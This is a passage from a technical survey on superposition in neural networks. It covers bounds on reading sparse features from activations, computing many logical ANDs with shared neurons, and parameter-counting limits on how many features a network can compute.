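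Whether features can be read correctly from linearly dependent directions depends on the permitted inputs. Suppose three features are represented in two dimensions by unit vectors w₁, w₂ and w₃, spaced 120° apart, and each is read by taking a dot product with its vector. If every feature is either 0 or 1 and at most two are on at once, a feature that is on alone has a reading of 1, two that are on together have readings of 1/2 each, and an absent feature never has a reading above 0. A threshold at 1/4 is therefore always right. If values can also be negative, some inputs with at most two nonzero values become indistinguishable. Since w₁ + w₂ = −w₃, setting the first two features to 1 produces the same vector as setting the third to −1. In general, the difference between two inputs with k nonzero values each can have up to 2k nonzero values, so telling all such inputs apart requires every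 set of 2k directions to be linearly independent, which takes at least 2k dimensions.

Small overlaps between feature directions are not necessary either, because a linear readout needs each probe vector to be nearly orthogonal to the *other* features' directions, which the feature directions themselves need not be. We can take any code that works and add the same component, of length 3 along a new axis, to every feature direction, then add a component of the same length along a second new axis to every probe vector. All the readings stay the same because no dot product between a probe vector and a feature direction changes. But any two feature directions now have a cosine of about 0.9, and a feature's direction has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own probe vector. This is a simplified version of a construction by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*.

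### One linear readout for every input

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be if a designer may choose all the feature directions and probe vectors, but must then face every possible input. An input may have up to k nonzero values between −1 and 1, and every one of the m readings has to be within ε of the true value. They prove that a width of order

k² log m

is enough for a fixed ε. The proof uses random directions with entries of ±1/√d. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than ε/k is at most 2exp(−dε²/(2k²)), and there are about m²/2 pairs, so a width of order k² log m/ε² keeps all the overlaps below ε/k at once. Even if k of them have the same sign, they add up to less than ε.

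They also prove that one can't do much better. The width must be at least of order

(k²/log k) log(m/k)

In the proof, two features are a bad pair if the probe vector of one overlaps the direction of the other by more than ε/k. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a table with 1s on its diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. The table of overlaps has rank at most d, so if d is too small, every group of about m/(4k) features must contain a bad pair. By Turán's theorem from graph theory, there are then enough bad pairs that some probe vector overlaps with at least 2k other features by more than ε/k each. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so an input with just those k features on pushes the reading off by more than ε.

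This version of the lower bound applies only if ε exceeds √(5k³/m). For 50 active features out of a million, that is 0.79, too large an error to be interesting for on/off features. A second theorem covers this case because it requires only that a threshold separate the inputs with a feature from those without it. It also applies to readouts that add an offset and a ReLU, since an increasing function can't reorder the readings. For fixed k, the number of possible features can still grow exponentially with d.

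### Reading all the features together

*Compressed sensing*, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover a sparse list of values from a small number of weighted sums. Elhage and colleagues connected it with superposition in 2022. Its best-known readout considers every list of feature values that would produce the observed activation vector exactly, and picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Classical results by Emmanuel Candès, Terence Tao, David Donoho and others show that with suitable directions this recovers every input with k active features, without any error, at a width of order

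k log(m/k)

Directions are suitable if every small group of them is close to orthogonal as a group, a condition called *restricted isometry*. Random directions satisfy it with high probability, but Ardestanizadeh, Cheraghchi and Shokrollahi note in *Bit Precision Analysis for Compressed Sensing* (2009) that no efficient way was known to check whether a given set does.

Four features in three dimensions are enough to show the advantage. The first three features point along the coordinate axes, and the fourth points equally along all three, so w₄ = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)/√3. At most two features are on at once. Any probe vector for the fourth feature, scaled to read 1 when that feature is on alone, gives readings for the other three that add up to √3. Those three features form three pairs, whose readings add up to 2√3 and average about 1.15. At least one pair therefore reads more than 1 even though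 the fourth feature is off, so no linear readout with a threshold can detect the fourth feature reliably.

Suppose the first two features are on, so the activation vector is (1, 1, 0). An explanation that includes the fourth feature at a small positive value t must also reduce each of the first two by t/√3 and set the third to −t/√3 to cancel the surplus. This raises the sum of absolute values from 2 to about 2 + 0.42t, and a negative t raises it even more. The correct answer therefore has the smallest sum, and the same is true for every other on/off input with at most two features on. The joint readout fits the whole vector at once, so it can remove interference that depends on which other features are present, whereas a fixed linear readout can't because it weighs the activations the same way on every input.

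With 50 active features out of a million, the orders of growth give these values. They omit constant factors and use natural logarithms, so they show the size of the gap better than the widths themselves:

| Readout | Inputs it must handle | Order of the width | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, enough | all | k² log m | 34,500 |
| Linear, necessary | all | (k²/log k) log(m/k) | 6,300 |
| Sparse optimization | all | k log(m/k) | 500 |
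| Linear, enough | any one fixed in advance, with high probability | k log m | 690 |

No stable readout can improve on the third row, where stable means that the readout's error is at most proportional to how far the input is from being sparse. Do Ba, Indyk and colleagues prove this in *Lower Bounds for Sparse Recovery* (2011) by adding up about log m sparse vectors at different scales, which packs on the order of k log(m/k) × log m bits into one input. A stable readout could recover all of these bits. Each of the d numbers, suitably rounded, carries only about log m bits, so d must be at least on the order of k log(m/k). *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) points out that the bound applies even to readouts with unlimited computing power, because it depends only on how much information the numbers carry.

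Joint reading takes more computation than a linear readout. One common method, iterative hard thresholding, computes the activation vector that its current estimate would produce and subtracts it from the real one. It then takes the dot product of the difference with each of the m directions, corrects its estimates, keeps the k largest and repeats. With a million features and 4,096 dimensions, each round takes about 4 billion multiplications, while a linear readout of one feature takes 4,096.

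In *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations*, Kleyko, Bybee and colleagues (2023) tested ten methods of reading the same memory code, which stored lists of symbols in 500 dimensions. The best methods combined sparse optimization with a procedure that repeatedly fixes the most certain symbol and subtracts its vector. They retrieved 1.40 bits per dimension with 5 possible symbols and 1.26 with 100, compared with about 1.20 and 0.60 for the best earlier results, but they needed several orders of magnitude more operations than plain dot products. Subtraction helps only while most of the guesses are right, because subtracting a wrong symbol adds interference. With few possible symbols, plain dot products still did better than chance at high noise levels where the elaborate methods did not.

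A neuron in the next layer is a linear readout followed by a simple nonlinear function, so it belongs with the linear readouts. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out an iterative sparse readout over several steps. The proof shows that joint reading is possible for a language model, but not that training produces it.

### Typical inputs

The memory theory of the previous section works with a linear readout and a width of order k log m. This is compatible with the k² lower bound because the width needed depends on whether the code must work for every set of up to k items or only for one set fixed in advance. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, prove both kinds of result for the same random code and the same threshold at half the signal. Their guarantee for every set needs a width that grows as k². If the set is fixed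 before the directions are drawn at random, a width of order k log m is enough for that set with high probability.

The gap arises because interference adds up differently depending on the signs of the overlaps. When the signs are random, the interference is typically √(k/d), so keeping it small requires a width d proportional to k. But someone who knows the directions can pick k features whose overlaps with one probe vector all have the same sign. The interference is then about k/√d, and keeping it small requires d proportional to k².

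The constants are available for this comparison. For on/off features and a threshold at 1/2, Vompa's bound guarantees that all m readings are right, with failure probability at most δ, if the width is at least

8k ln(2m/δ)

For k = 50, m = one million and δ = 1%, that is about 7,600 dimensions. The bound is conservative, since the earlier detection calculation gives a width of about 3,100 for a similar error rate. But there are about 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 features out of a million, so a code that fails on 1% of them still fails on about 10²³³ inputs. Ruling out all failures with the same formula requires dividing δ by the number of possible inputs. The logarithm of that number is roughly k ln(m/k), and the formula multiplies it by 8k, so the k² term returns and the required width rises to about 225,000.

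The memory theory also uses a looser standard for success. A threshold ignores any error smaller than the margin, and choosing the largest reading only requires the correct symbol's reading to exceed the others. The reduction from k² to k comes from accepting failure on rare inputs. The second theorem of Garg and colleagues shows that a threshold alone does not achieve it.

Vompa argues that networks normally operate in this second regime. That seems right for ordinary text, where nobody has deliberately chosen features that interfere. However, the guarantee assumes that the directions are independent of which features occur together. It doesn't cover features whose directions training has aligned, or inputs chosen by someone who knows the directions. These exceptions matter for anyone who relies on probes.

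### Precision

All these widths apply to readouts that must tolerate small errors. Without that requirement, one exact number could record every on/off feature in its digits, and Ardestanizadeh and colleagues describe a method that recovers k active features with arbitrary values from 2k exact numbers.

With finite precision, a limit follows from counting. If each of d coordinates lies between −R and R and a readout can distinguish values at least δ apart, there are at most (1 + 2R/δ)ᵈ distinguishable vectors. A layer that has to represent N different inputs therefore needs

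log₂ N ≤ d log₂(1 + 2R/δ)

Specifying which 50 of a million features are on takes about 782 bits. This requires at least 782 dimensions if each coordinate reliably stores one bit, or 98 if each stores eight. A layer with 4,096 dimensions has more than enough in either case, so the tighter limits on reading come from interference and the choice of readout.

Saving dimensions by using more digits also takes many bits. The method with 2k numbers treats the activations like an error-correcting code and solves equations for the positions of the active features. For on/off features, Ardestanizadeh and colleagues' analysis requires on the order of k log(m/k) bits of precision in each of the 2k numbers. The total is on the order of k² log(m/k) bits, about k times the minimum needed to identify the active features. Current networks store each activation in 8 to 32 bits, so they couldn't use such a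 code for 50 active features out of a million.

### When the directions are unknown

Every readout so far starts from known feature directions. In a trained network, someone has to find those directions first, which Shi and colleagues treat as a separate problem with its own assumptions. Suppose two features always occur together. The activations then contain only the sum w₁ + w₂, which infinitely many pairs of directions share. No amount of such data can determine the right pair, even though a readout given the directions might work perfectly.

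Accurate reconstruction does not show that a method has found the network's true features either, because any d linearly independent directions can reproduce every activation vector exactly, whatever those features are. Identifying the true directions requires an additional assumption, usually that only a few features are active at a time. Sparse autoencoders rely on this assumption, and Shi and colleagues review results on when it is enough. One analysis found that the best possible autoencoder recovers the true features only if they are extremely sparse. A more favourable result applies when an algorithm can choose a function's inputs and observe noisy outputs. If the function is a sum of terms that each depend on the input along one direction, the algorithm can find those directions under some conditions on the terms, even if there are more directions than dimensions.

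Labelled examples make it easier to read a property that someone has named in advance, because fitting one probe vector doesn't require knowing the rest of the code. The probe gives a direction for reading the feature, which may differ from the direction in which the network writes it. Sparse autoencoders likewise learn one set of vectors for reading and another for reconstruction, and Garg and colleagues' construction shows that a feature's two vectors can be nearly orthogonal and both correct.

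## Computing many logical ANDs with shared neurons

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) study how many new features a single layer can compute, rather than how many existing features can be read out from it. Their task, which they call the universal AND, is to compute the logical AND of every pair of m on/off features. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of outputs, q, is about m²/2.

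The direct solution, one ReLU(x + y − 1) neuron per pair, would need about 500 billion neurons for a million features. Hänni and colleagues let the pairs share neurons instead, which works if few features are on at once. A layer that computes all the ANDs is also useful for other functions, because any function of two on/off inputs is a weighted sum of the inputs, their AND and a constant. The exclusive or, for example, is x + y − 2(x AND y).

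### What counts as computing an AND

If we can apply a threshold at the end, the task needs no neurons. The sum x + y is 2 when both inputs are on and at most 1 otherwise, so a threshold of 3/2 computes the AND. The AND is therefore *linearly separable* in the weak sense that some weighted sum is higher on every input that has the feature than on every input that lacks it.

Hänni and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that each AND be *ε-linearly represented*. This means that some weighted sum of the activations, plus a constant, is within ε of the AND's value (0 or 1) on every permitted input. Without neurons, the best such sum for x AND y is (x + y)/2 − 1/4, which is off by 1/4 in every case. No other weighted sum has a smaller worst-case error, because its values at "neither" and "both" must add up to the same total as its values at "only x" and "only y", whereas the true values of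 the AND add up to 1 and 0 respectively. The layer must therefore bring the error below 1/4.

The smaller error matters when a later layer combines several results. Suppose it needs the sum of (a AND b) and (c AND d). Adding the two best linear approximations gives (a + b + c + d)/2 − 1/2. This equals 1/2 both when only a and b are on and when only a and c are on, although the correct answers are 1 and 0. If each AND instead has a reading within ε of its true value, the sum is within 2ε of the correct answer.

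A margin also lets a neuron combine two features nonlinearly. If the readings r₁ and r₂ are each within ε of the true values, ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1) is within 2ε of their AND. With ε = 0.1, the output is at most 0.2 when the AND is 0 and at least 0.8 when the AND is 1.

There is no such guarantee for separable features. In an example from Hänni and colleagues, the activation vector can be any point in a square whose coordinates run from −1 to 1, and each of two features is on when its corresponding coordinate is positive. Both features are on at (0.001, 1), but only the second is on at (−0.001, 1). These points are 0.002 apart, so a layer needs enormous weights to output a value near 1 at the first point and near 0 at the second. Other such pairs are even closer together, so no fixed layer can compute the AND with a fixed margin.

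An MLP layer can make the AND linearly separable here, contrary to what Hänni and colleagues conclude and Shi and colleagues repeat. The smaller of the two coordinates, x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is positive exactly when both features are on, and three ReLU neurons are enough to compute it. The argument from Hänni and colleagues does rule out a readout with a fixed margin, and this weaker conclusion is enough to justify the stricter definition.

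### Fourteen neurons for 28 pairs

The shared design is easiest to follow in a small case. Take eight inputs and place them at the corners of a cube, with 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order around the top and 5, 6, 7 and 8 directly beneath them. Each neuron connects to four inputs with weight 1 and has an offset of −1, so its activation is the number of its inputs that are on, minus one, or zero if none is on. There are 14 neurons:

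- six for the faces of the cube, such as {1, 2, 3, 4}
- six for the rectangles that cut diagonally through it, such as {1, 2, 7, 8}
- two for the sets of alternating corners, {1, 3, 6, 8} and {2, 4, 5, 7}

Every pair of inputs then shares exactly three neurons, and every group of three inputs shares exactly one. The readout for the AND of a pair averages the three neurons connected to both inputs. For inputs 1 and 2, these are the neurons with input sets {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5, 6} and {1, 2, 7, 8}. The 14 neurons serve 28 pairs, and each neuron contributes to six of them.

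| Inputs on | Reading of 1 AND 2 | Reading of 1 AND 3 | Reading of 3 AND 4 | Reading of 3 AND 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 8 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 2, 6, 8 | 5/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In every row, only the first of these four ANDs is true. With two inputs on, its reading is 1 and no false pair has a reading above 1/3, so a threshold of 1/2 classifies all 28 pairs correctly. With three inputs on, that threshold fails because a false pair with one member on has a reading of 2/3. With four inputs on, such a pair has a reading of 1, the same as a true pair when only two inputs are on, so no fixed threshold works for all three rows.

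Interference is more likely for the pair 1 AND 3 than for 3 AND 4. Input 1 is on, so each of its three neurons needs only one more active input to fire. Every other active input shares one of those neurons and adds 1/3 to the reading. Inputs 3 and 4 are both off, so a neuron for that pair fires only if it connects to two of the active inputs, which happens less often.

### Random subsets and their errors

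For large m, Hänni and colleagues connect each neuron to each input at random with probability p, again using weight 1 and an offset of −1. Each pair of inputs shares about dp² neurons, whose outputs the readout averages. They set p = (log² m)/√d, so each pair shares about log⁴ m neurons. The chance that any pair shares far fewer falls faster than any power of 1/m.

Suppose k inputs are on, and consider the reading of one pair.

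- **Both members are on.** Every shared neuron has an activation of at least 1. Each of the other k − 2 active inputs connects to a given shared neuron with probability p, so the reading averages 1 + (k − 2)p.
- **One member is on.** A shared neuron's activation is the number of other active inputs that connect to it. The reading should be 0 but averages (k − 1)p.
- **Neither is on.** A shared neuron fires only if at least two active inputs connect to it. If kp is small, the reading averages about k²p²/2.

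The second case dominates. With the chosen p, its error is about k(log² m)/√d, while the third case gives about k²(log⁴ m)/(2d). The bounds in the paper are larger by a factor of order k, because they are calculated as if every neuron that wrongly fires had its maximum possible activation.

The error (k − 1)p is always positive, so averaging over more neurons steadies the reading around (k − 1)p but does not move it toward zero. Only lowering p does that. If k doubles, p has to halve, and the layer then needs four times as many neurons to keep the same number shared by each pair. The width therefore grows roughly as k², which is why the method depends on sparsity.

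The same design works for ANDs of n inputs if the offset is −(n − 1). But a group of n inputs shares only dpⁿ neurons, so p has to rise to (log² m)/d^(1/n). When all but one of the inputs in the group are on, the error is again about kp, so it shrinks only as d^(−1/n). Halving the error takes eight times as many neurons for a three-input AND, compared with four times as many for a two-input AND.

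### How wide the layer has to be

For inputs on separate neurons, the theorem states that a width of order

(log⁸ m)/ε²

is enough to read every pairwise AND to within ε, for any fixed k. It covers every input with at most k features on, not only typical ones. The width is *polylogarithmic* in m, meaning that it grows only as a power of the logarithm, while the number of ANDs grows as m². The direct solution eventually loses by an enormous factor.

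The theorem's construction may need fewer neurons than the direct solution only when m is very large. As Shi and colleagues point out, log⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features if the logarithm has base 2. Dividing by ε² for an error of 0.1 gives 2.5 × 10¹², five times as many neurons as the direct solution uses. With natural logarithms, log⁸ m is only 1.3 × 10⁹, and the theorem doesn't specify a base because it leaves out constant factors. The errors in the cases above require only (log⁴ m)/ε² neurons, which the proof sketch rounds up to the eighth power. The theorem therefore shows how the required width grows, but doesn't give a width that anyone could use.

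A direct calculation with a standard tail bound is more informative. If exactly three of a million features are on and p is 2.1%, about 1.3 million neurons keep all 500 billion readings within 0.1 of the correct values on at least nine inputs in ten. Each pair shares about 590 neurons, and the layer computes more than 300,000 ANDs per neuron. With 50 features on, the same calculation requires nearly a billion neurons. That is a 500th of what the direct solution needs, but far more than the roughly 16,000 neurons in an MLP layer of a transformer with a 4,096-dimensional stream.

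The strict standard of error accounts for much of this. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) derives explicit widths of order k log m for reading pairwise ANDs from a random code, but it gives each AND its own threshold unit.

### Inputs already in superposition

So far every input has had its own coordinate, so only the new features share neurons. In a transformer, however, the inputs to an MLP layer are themselves in superposition. Hänni and colleagues keep the same design but first read each input feature from the activation vector by taking the vector's dot product with the feature's direction. This readout and the weighted sums that feed the neurons are both linear, so a single weight matrix can do them together.

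Interference puts each reading off by about √(k/d). A neuron connects to about mp features, which is m/√d apart from logarithms, and it adds up all their readings. If the errors have random signs, their sum is about

√(m/√d) × √(k/d) = √(mk/d^1.5)

To keep this error small, the width must be at least about (mk)^(2/3), or m^(2/3) when k is fixed. Nearly all the error comes from features that are off, because a neuron adds up the readings of all its connected features, whether they are on or off.

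Hänni and colleagues give two different exponents for the width in this case. It is of order m^(2/3) in the abstract and √m/ε² in the main text's theorem, both up to logarithmic factors. For a million features, these widths are 10,000 and 1,000, ignoring the logarithmic factors and ε.

A theorem in the appendix supports the exponent 2/3 for about m chosen pairs, rather than all m²/2. It requires ε²(m/d)√(d/k) to be small, where ε is now the error in reading the input features. (The printed condition multiplies by d, but the proof needs to divide by d.) For random directions and fixed k, ε is about 1/√d, so the condition becomes d ≥ m^(2/3), again ignoring logarithms. The estimate above gives the same exponent for all pairs.

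The appendix derives the √m version from this theorem in one line, by setting all but √m of the inputs to zero and choosing every pair of the remaining ones. But the resulting layer has width m^(2/3) and handles only √m inputs, so it has more neurons than inputs. The derivation does not show that a width of √m is enough for m inputs. Shi and colleagues list the √m width in their survey without checking this step.

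However, neither exponent is a limit on what a layer can do. The 2/3 exponent comes from a design in which each neuron sums many separate readings, and Hänni and colleagues also describe a layer that avoids this.

### Layers with random weights

That layer is untrained, with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution and all offsets set to zero. Hänni and colleagues prove that such a layer makes all pairwise ANDs readable to within ε, at a width of order 1/ε² apart from logarithmic factors, again for fixed k. Only the readout is designed for the task. To read the AND of x and y, it adds the outputs of neurons whose weights for the two inputs have the same sign, subtracts the outputs of neurons whose weights differ in sign, and rescales the result.

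Four neurons, one for each combination of signs, show why this works:

| Weights on x and y | Sign in the readout | Only x on | Only y on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | + | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, −1 | − | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1 | − | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | + | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the signed sum | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When y is off, its weight has no effect on the activations, so the neurons form pairs with equal activations and opposite signs in the readout, which cancel. The same happens when x is off. When both are on, the ReLU keeps the 2 from the first neuron but changes the −2 from the last to 0, so they don't cancel. Without the ReLU, the signed sum would be zero in every column.

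Other active inputs weaken the signal. Suppose a third input is on, with weight 1 on all four neurons. The false readings remain exactly 0, but when x and y are both on, the activations become 3, 1, 1 and 0, and the reading falls to 1/2. With a weight of 2, the reading falls to 0 because all four neurons are then on the linear part of the ReLU. Only neurons whose total input from the other features is close to zero contribute to the signal.

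In a wide random layer, the total from k active features typically has a size of √k, so the share of neurons whose total is close enough to zero falls as 1/√k. The signal per neuron falls at the same rate, while the noise per neuron grows as √k. Averaging over d neurons reduces the noise by a factor of √d, so the error of the rescaled reading is of order k/√d, with a standard deviation of about 2.8k/√d for large k. For 50 active features out of a million, keeping all readings within 0.1 on nine inputs in ten takes about 100 million neurons, roughly a tenth of what the random subsets need.

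The signal depends on k, so the readout can rescale it correctly only if the number of active features stays about the same across inputs. The precise theorem therefore assumes activation vectors of nearly constant length. To handle vectors of varying length, Hänni and colleagues add a small network in front that evens out the lengths, which increases the depth from one layer to three.

Random weights work much better when the inputs are in superposition. A random matrix turns nearly orthogonal feature directions into nearly independent lists of weights, so each neuron responds to the superposed features almost as if they had separate coordinates. Hänni and colleagues prove that all pairwise ANDs are readable with an error of about 1/√d, up to logarithmic factors, when k is fixed and m is any fixed power of d. For example, a layer could have d³ input features and about d⁶/2 readable ANDs.

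*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) explains why a dense layer can beat the sparse design. With p = (log² m)/√d, each pair shares about log⁴ m neurons however wide the layer is, so a readout of the sparse design averages over only that many. In a dense layer, every neuron contributes to every AND. Newgas estimates that, ignoring constants, the variance of a reading is k²/d for the dense layer and k/(√d log² m) for the sparse one, so the dense layer is better as long as k stays below about √d/(log² m). Small networks that Newgas trained on the task learned a dense solution with the same pattern of signs as in the table above. Freezing the first layer at random values and training only the readout produced a similar pattern.

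These widths include only the neurons that compute the ANDs, not the readouts. Each AND in a dense layer needs its own readout with d weights, so the full set of readouts for a million features would contain 500 billion times d weights. A following layer with d neurons can compute only d weighted sums of the activations, so it can use very few of the ANDs separately. Anyone who fits a probe can read the rest, though the network may never use them.

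## The limit set by the number of parameters

A wide random layer makes every pairwise AND readable, regardless of which ones the network needs. A network that has to compute a particular list of ANDs, and write each result where a later layer reads it, must also store that list in its *parameters*, the weights and offsets. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, use this requirement to derive a limit on how many features a network can compute. Computing q features takes on the order of q log q bits of parameters. If the network has a fixed number of layers, its width must be at least of order √(q log q), so a network of width d can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features.

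### Counting the orderings

An ordered list of q pairs of input features defines the task. Output 1 must be the AND of the first pair, output 2 the AND of the second, and so on. The order matters because a later layer reads each output along a direction fixed in advance. If two networks compute the same ANDs but write them to different directions, the later layer receives different information.

Fix the architecture and the q pairs, and let only the order vary. There are q! orders, and the architecture must be able to realise each of them with some setting of its parameters. One setting can't realise two orders, because a network with fixed parameters gives only one answer to each input. B bits have 2ᴮ settings, so

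B ≥ log₂ q! ≈ q log₂ q − 1.44q

Four outputs, for example, can be arranged in 24 orders. A 2-by-2 matrix of one-bit weights has only 16 settings, so it can't produce them all. To be able to produce every order of 1,000 outputs, the parameters must hold about 8,530 bits.

This argument doesn't depend on how the network computes. Adler and Shavit allow the output to be any function of the parameters and the input, even one that no computer could evaluate, so a better activation function or pattern of connections can't avoid the bound. The bound holds whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition. The same count also applies when the network does no logic and only moves m features to new positions.

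If the pairs can vary, the parameters still need many bits even when the network may output its ANDs in any order. They must specify which q of the m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs to compute, which takes at least q log₂(m(m − 1)/(2q)) bits. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that is about 8,960 bits, slightly more than specifying the order required. The requirement shrinks as the list approaches the full set of pairs. It is only of order q bits if q is half of all pairs, and the bound is zero if the list contains every pair, because there is nothing to choose.

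### Allowing for errors

Real networks make mistakes, so a useful bound has to allow for some. *A Lay Introduction to "On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition"*, which shares an author with the all-pairs work, says the basic counting argument is arguably obvious but surprisingly hard to make rigorous when errors are allowed.

With 1,000 features and 1,000 listed ANDs, only 1,000 of the 499,500 inputs with exactly two features on make a listed AND true. A network that always outputs zeros would therefore be right on 99.8% of these inputs without storing anything. To avoid this, Adler and Shavit measure errors on only q inputs, one for each listed pair, with just that pair on. Each of these inputs makes exactly one output true, so the correct answers together reveal the order in which the pairs are listed.

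Suppose the network may be wrong on a share ε of these q inputs, where ε is below 1/2. One setting might then be acceptable for two orders that differ on only a few inputs, so the proof counts only a collection of orders in which any two differ on more than 2εq inputs. As in an error-correcting code, no setting can be within εq mistakes of two of them. One can build such a collection by repeatedly picking an order and discarding every order too close to it. Each pick removes at most q!/((1 − 2ε)q)! orders, so the collection has at least ((1 − 2ε)q)! members. For 1,000 outputs and a 10% error rate, this lowers the requirement from 8,530 bits to about 6,570. For any fixed ε below 1/2, the requirement is still of order q log q.

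The version without a fixed order weakens more when errors are allowed. Adler and Shavit prove only that on the order of q bits are required, for ε below 1/8 and lists of at most half the possible pairs.

### From parameters to width

A network with L layers, each a d-by-d matrix of b-bit weights, has bLd² bits of weights. Ignoring the offsets, its width must satisfy

d ≥ √(log₂(q!)/(bL))

If b and L are constants, the right-hand side is of order √(q log q). Solving for q gives the ceiling of order d²/log d.

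The bound depends on both the number of layers and the precision of the weights. It counts the weights of all layers together, so under this bound a network with 100 layers could be ten times narrower than a network with one. If precision were unlimited, a single weight could record the whole order in its digits, and there would be no limit on width. If the precision grows in proportion to log d, the ceiling rises to d². Hänni and colleagues informally estimate that a network can store and compute with about d² features, up to logarithmic factors, and suggest that the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders should grow at this rate. But a residual stream collects the outputs of many layers, so the ceiling for one layer does not limit the number of features the stream might carry.

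Calculations of interference lead to a similar limit. Apollo Research's *Circuits in Superposition* packs many small networks into a large one and finds that the number that fit depends on their total parameters, not their neurons. A footnote gives the reason: "We can't specify more operations than we have bits to specify them in." *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects the earlier post's error calculation for networks with several layers. If each small network has w neurons per layer and at most a of them are in use at once, the corrected design fits about

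d²/(a²w²)

of them, ignoring logarithms. Each small network has w² weights per layer, so together they cannot have more weights than the large network's d². This calculation applies to one design, while the count applies to every design, but both give a ceiling that grows roughly as d².

### Storing and computing

For a fixed number of active features, a layer needs only on the order of log q dimensions to store which of q features are present. This is exponentially smaller than √(q log q), the lower bound on the width needed to compute q features. For a million features, ignoring constants and using natural logarithms, the two values are about 14 and 3,700. According to Adler and Shavit, nobody had previously shown that the number of features a layer can compute must be less than exponential in its width.

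The gap arises because activations and weights hold different information. The activation vector only has to record the answer for one input. If k of the q outputs are on, that takes roughly k log₂(q/k) bits, which is small when k is small. The weights have to specify all q outputs, including those that are off on this input, so they need about log q bits per output however small k is.

### A network that nearly reaches the limit

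Adler and Shavit also construct a network that computes any ordered list of q pairwise ANDs with a constant number of layers and a width of order √q log q. The inputs and outputs are both in superposition, and the answers are exact as long as at most two input features are on.

The method is easiest to follow when the task is to move q features to new positions. Each feature has a random set of about log q coordinates and adds 1 to each of them when it is on. To read a feature, one averages the coordinates in its set. The method consists of reading all the features, reordering the readings and writing them back. Each step is a matrix multiplication with no nonlinear function in between, so one can multiply the matrices in advance and keep only the resulting d-by-d matrix, which moves the features without computing the q separate readings.

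The interference determines the width. Suppose one feature is on. The reading of any absent feature should be 0 but averages (log q)/d, because the two sets sometimes overlap. About (q log q)/d features write to each coordinate, so the total false contribution to a coordinate averages

q(log q)²/d²

If d is c√q log q, this equals 1/c², and a large enough constant c keeps it below 1/4. Two ReLU steps then turn values up to 1/4 into 0 and values of 3/4 or more into 1.

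Computing ANDs needs an extra step, and the best method depends on how many outputs each input affects. A feature such as "this text is in French" might appear in thousands of ANDs, while the name of a particular village might appear in only two. Adler and Shavit call an input *light* if it appears in at most q^(1/4) outputs and *heavy* otherwise.

If both inputs of an AND are light, the network assigns the output a random set of about log q coordinates, and both inputs write to it. With an offset of −1, these coordinates are 1 if both inputs are on and 0 if only one is. The next matrix averages over the set and writes the result in a new code. An input that appears in t outputs writes to about t log q coordinates, so two unrelated active inputs overlap by chance in about (t log q)²/d coordinates. When t is q^(1/4) and d is √q log q, the overlap is about log q coordinates, which is still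 manageable. Heavier inputs would overlap in too many.

Heavy inputs therefore use a different scheme, similar to the random subsets in the all-pairs construction. Each heavy input has one random set of coordinates that does not depend on which outputs use it, and the readout for a pair of inputs averages the coordinates that their sets share. These sets are much larger, with about q^(1/4) log q coordinates each, but at most 2q^(3/4) inputs can be heavy because the q outputs have 2q input places.

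To compute the AND of a light input and a heavy one, the network combines the two methods and writes the light input only into the sets of its heavy partners. This fails for inputs that appear in more than √q outputs, because too many light inputs would then share one set. Those inputs have separate coordinates in the incoming code, and an extra neuron switches off this part of the network whenever two of them are on. The part for heavy pairs computes the AND of two such inputs.

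The width exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √(log q), ignoring constants, which is about 3.7 for a million outputs. The network has on the order of q log² q weights. Most of them are small multiples of one common value, so a variable-length code can store them in a constant number of bits each on average. The network's size in bits is therefore within a factor of log q of the lower bound.

This close match holds only for very sparse inputs. To handle k active features, Adler and Shavit make many copies of the problem and distribute the features among them at random, so that every active pair is alone together in at least one copy. The probability of separating a given pair from the other k − 2 active features is only about 1/2ᵏ⁻¹, and the width grows by a factor of order k2ᵏ log m. For ten active features out of a million, that factor is about 140,000. The exponential growth comes from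 this method, and the lower bound does not show that it is necessary. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the number of circuits falls only in inverse proportion to the square of the number in use.

A single layer probably needs its inputs to be somewhat sparse. Adler and Shavit report that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams observed that a layer computing the ANDs with somewhat fewer neurons than outputs would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture if it worked for inputs with any number of features on. The conjecture is that finding two vectors of 0s and 1s with no 1 in the same place takes essentially as long as comparing every pair.

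### Why all the ANDs can cost less than some of them

The all-pairs construction computes about m²/2 ANDs with a number of neurons that grows only as a power of log m. But the lower bound for q = m²/2 seems to require a width of order m√(log m), which is much larger.

The two results are compatible because the all-pairs task is a single task with a fixed list of outputs. One parameter setting is therefore enough, and selecting it takes log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Computing every AND takes less information than computing a chosen tenth of them, just as "print every word in the dictionary" is a shorter instruction than a list of 10,000 words.

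The all-pairs widths also leave out the readouts. Fitting one readout for each AND, in a particular order, takes qd weights in total, which is more than enough to store the q log q bits that specify the order. Adler and Shavit's bound on parameters still applies here, but their bound on width does not, because it assumes that every matrix is d by d.

In a network of fixed width d, the number of parameters again limits how many ANDs later layers can use. The d-by-d matrix that follows has to select those ANDs and write each to its proper direction. Because it has only d² weights, it can do this for an arbitrary ordered selection of at most about d²/log d ANDs.

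### A special function can be much cheaper

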